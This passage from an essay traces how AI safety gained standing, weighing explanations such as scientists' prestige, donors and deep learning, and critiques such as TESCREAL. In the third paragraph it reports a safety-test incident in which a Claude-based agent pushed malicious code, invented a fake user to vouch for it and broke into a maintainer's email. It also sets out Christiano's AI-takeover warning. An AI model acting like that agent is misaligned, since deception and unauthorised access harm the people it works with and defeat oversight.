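The Future of Life Institute (FLI) went further in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement's page shows 134,015 signatures. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. In 2015, both professors and company founders could sign an FLI letter because it did not call for a halt to any work.

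Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), but by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of human extinction seemed a not unreasonable estimate.

Two months later Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Hinton hosts in Toronto, on the evenings of 9 to 11 November. He opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover. AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that people make today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military.

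The reasoning resembled what Russell had said in San Juan. Companies train AI systems to score highly with human raters, and Christiano and Hinton argued that a high score is not the same as pursuing what people want. In *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, Field (2026) retells Christiano's example from a British government safety test. To complete its task, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When the human maintainer stood in the way, the agent invented another user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email.

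The agent treated the maintainer as an obstacle to its task, like the person who might switch off Russell's coffee machine. One incident in a test cannot establish a three-year forecast, but it gives the argument a real example, which it lacked in 2015.

### Five explanations

The subject thus gained much of the standing it lacked in 2014, but this does not show that Russell and his colleagues were responsible. Four other explanations are plausible. *The AI Wars* (Conn 2015), FLI's own account of the year, lists several of them together: the growing popularity of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference, the open letters, the famous people in the press and Musk's $10 million. The explanations lead to somewhat different predictions.

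| Explanation | When the subject should grow | Who should join | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work by MIRI and FHI | From the 2000s | People already in their circles | Fewer than five full-time alignment researchers by mid-2014 |
| Bostrom's book | From July 2014 | Readers from any field | Musk recommended it within weeks, but Russell was already convinced |
| Musk's money and fame | From 2015 until the grants ran out | Researchers who needed money | 300 applicants in 2015, but the fastest growth in papers came years later |
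| The scientists' prestige | From early 2015 | Established professors and their students | Professors won most of the 2015 grants, but there were only nine main-conference papers in 2019 |
| Progress in deep learning | In step with AI's abilities | Machine learning researchers with no earlier link to the subject | Rapid growth after 2022, mostly from outside the safety organisations |

MIRI and FHI had argued their case for more than a decade without persuading the profession. The 2009 AAAI panel had prestige but offered no list of problems. In 2015 respected scientists backed a definite argument for the first time, and within months professors were applying for grants. This comparison suggests that prestige was necessary, but it can't isolate the effect of prestige because deep learning had also begun to succeed between 2009 and 2015.

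Bostrom's book can't explain Russell's conversion, since Russell had presented his argument in London eight months before the book appeared. The book may well explain Musk's interest. But Musk gave the letter from leading AI researchers as the reason for his gift, so those researchers were partly responsible for the influence his money had.

The explanations are also hard to separate because the scientists' efforts drew on outside money and ideas. Jaan Tallinn, who took up the subject before most scientists did, paid for much of the San Juan meeting, and the research agenda borrowed several of its problems from MIRI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and describes effective altruism as a strong influence on its direction. That short history doesn't include Russell.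 It is a fair account of where many of the ideas came from, but it doesn't explain why computer science departments became willing to work on them.

Deep learning best explains the size of the field today. Four years after the letter, the main conferences had only nine safety papers, which suggests that prestige alone was not enough. Opinions also changed as AI systems improved. Russell's reputation may have helped persuade Hinton and Bengio to sign in 2015, but it did not make them afraid, and neither warned of extinction until language models had become impressive. Hinton admitted in Toronto that he and his peers had assumed for most of their careers that more intelligent neural networks would be a good thing.

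Deep learning is a poorer explanation of what happened in 2015. The best systems of that year played Atari games and labelled photographs, and someone looking only at them would have had little reason to fund research on off switches. The scientists probably got the subject started in universities several years earlier than it would have been otherwise. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the subject had a centre at Berkeley, a revised textbook and a first generation of graduates who could supervise or hire newcomers. Nobody can say exactly how many years earlier it started, because there is no comparable field where senior scientists kept quiet.

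### Donors with a shared ideology

Some critics offer a sixth explanation, that the people who paid for the work mattered more than the scientists. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued this in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and trace its ideas to effective altruism, longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter enormously) and the study of existential risk.

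Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities through which the community sustains itself: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. An undergraduate might read *Superintelligence* in a student group, choose a career on the group's advice, and later write papers that the same community reads and funds. In an interview (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*), Ahmed added that some computer science professors took the community's money to get out of teaching for a semester, without asking about the ideology behind it. The money in that case came from the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose company collapsed in 2022.

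*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the study as a warning about a closed group that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in the same journal. They coined the label TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements that expect technology to transform humanity. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute, DAIR, summarises their thesis that the drive to build artificial general intelligence has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the language of safety helps companies avoid accountability. Tallinn and Musk, who gave much of the money for the events of 2015,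 are among the donors Gebru and Torres discuss, according to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025).

Gebru and Torres also argue on technical grounds that companies should build systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose. Engineers test a product against its intended use, and a system meant to do everything has no particular use to test it against. The same difficulty had come up in the 2015 research agenda, since nobody can verify a system without first stating what it is supposed to do. Their recommendation is good engineering advice, and a reader can accept it without accepting their claims about eugenics.

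The evidence that donors mattered is strong. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI, according to Transformer. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. Under its earlier name, it paid a firm $17,000 to promote Russell's *Human Compatible*. Someone who learned of the book from a newspaper could have mistaken the coverage for spontaneous interest.

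But Russell, Horvitz, Dietterich, Selman and Norvig had established themselves in ordinary AI research before any of these donors took an interest, and Open Philanthropy chose Russell largely for his existing reputation. Bengio and Hinton did not need these donors' grants to become famous. The concern is also older than the movements. Wiener published his warning about a machine's purpose in 1960, and Russell's 1995 textbook included the question of what would happen if AI succeeded.

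Torres told Hendrix that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about artificial general intelligence. That seems too strong, because in 1951 Turing was already discussing machines that would surpass us. The claim is more plausible for particular companies. Torres points out that Hassabis and Legg had ties to the movement before they founded DeepMind, which Tallinn helped finance.

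The conference papers offer a rough test of how far the donors' influence extends. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found them in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. The number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804. Even if the search missed a tenth of the links, more than 80% of the 2026 papers would have none.

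So most of the growth came from people whom these donors did not visibly pay. The donors could still have started it by funding researchers whom the others later cited, and a paper's acknowledgements don't list what someone read as a student. Money also influences research in ways other than paying for papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the companies' safety frameworks determine which tests get built, and that the tests then affect what research others can fund and publish.

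In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, objects to the TESCREAL label. Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they seldom state. But the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay causes deaths. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is over a factual question, whether AI might kill everyone within a few decades. The label fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky better than it fits Dietterich, who doubted the intelligence explosion but still worked on safety.

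### Present harms

The other main criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial, the editorial made this criticism and called narratives about existential risk unconstructive fearmongering. AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy group, says the talk diverts resources too, and cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research focused on alignment.

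*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps, each of which needs evidence. If investment in AI rose at the same time as talk of extinction, the talk might have caused the investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. Even if the talk did attract investors, someone would still have to show that the extra money made present harms harder to address.

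Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe change what the public worries about, in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants saw five headlines about AI catastrophe, others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and others saw none. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their rating of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18.

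One result in the second experiment did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Throughout, participants thought present harms more likely than extinction.

The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about two things at once, but they cannot show the effect on research budgets, where a dollar spent on alignment is not available for work on bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

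The scientists of 2015 devoted the first half of their agenda to near-term problems, and FLI's grants paid for some research on them. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, two leading critics of the harm AI does today, attended the Asilomar conference and opened the AI Now Institute in New York that November. So research on present harms was growing in the same years. It might have grown faster without the competition, but donors concerned mainly with extinction would probably not have funded research on bias instead.

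### The complaint that the letter was too mild

People who expect a catastrophe have the opposite complaint, that scientists who wrote of "potential pitfalls" in 2015 taught the profession to discuss extinction politely. They think this lost years in which a plain warning might have slowed the companies down. Soares, who had called the San Juan meeting the turning point, argued in 2025 that people who fear disaster should say so without embarrassment, because listeners take their cue from the speaker's tone.

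The 2023 statement partly supports the complaint, since its organisers still thought experts found it hard to mention the worst risks. Russell had used stronger words in his San Juan talk than those in the letter. Using those words in the letter would have given the public a more accurate idea of what he thought.

A more strongly worded letter would not have told the public what most of the other signatories thought. Selman and LeCun both played down the danger at the time, and Christiano expected gradual progress for years afterwards. Hinton would probably have refused to sign in 2015 the statement he signed in 2023. The mild wording can have delayed only people who were already frightened, and few professors were in January 2015. It did clearer harm with the companies, because Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever could all sign the letter and go on to compete in building the systems that Hinton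 and Christiano now fear, without breaking any promise in it.
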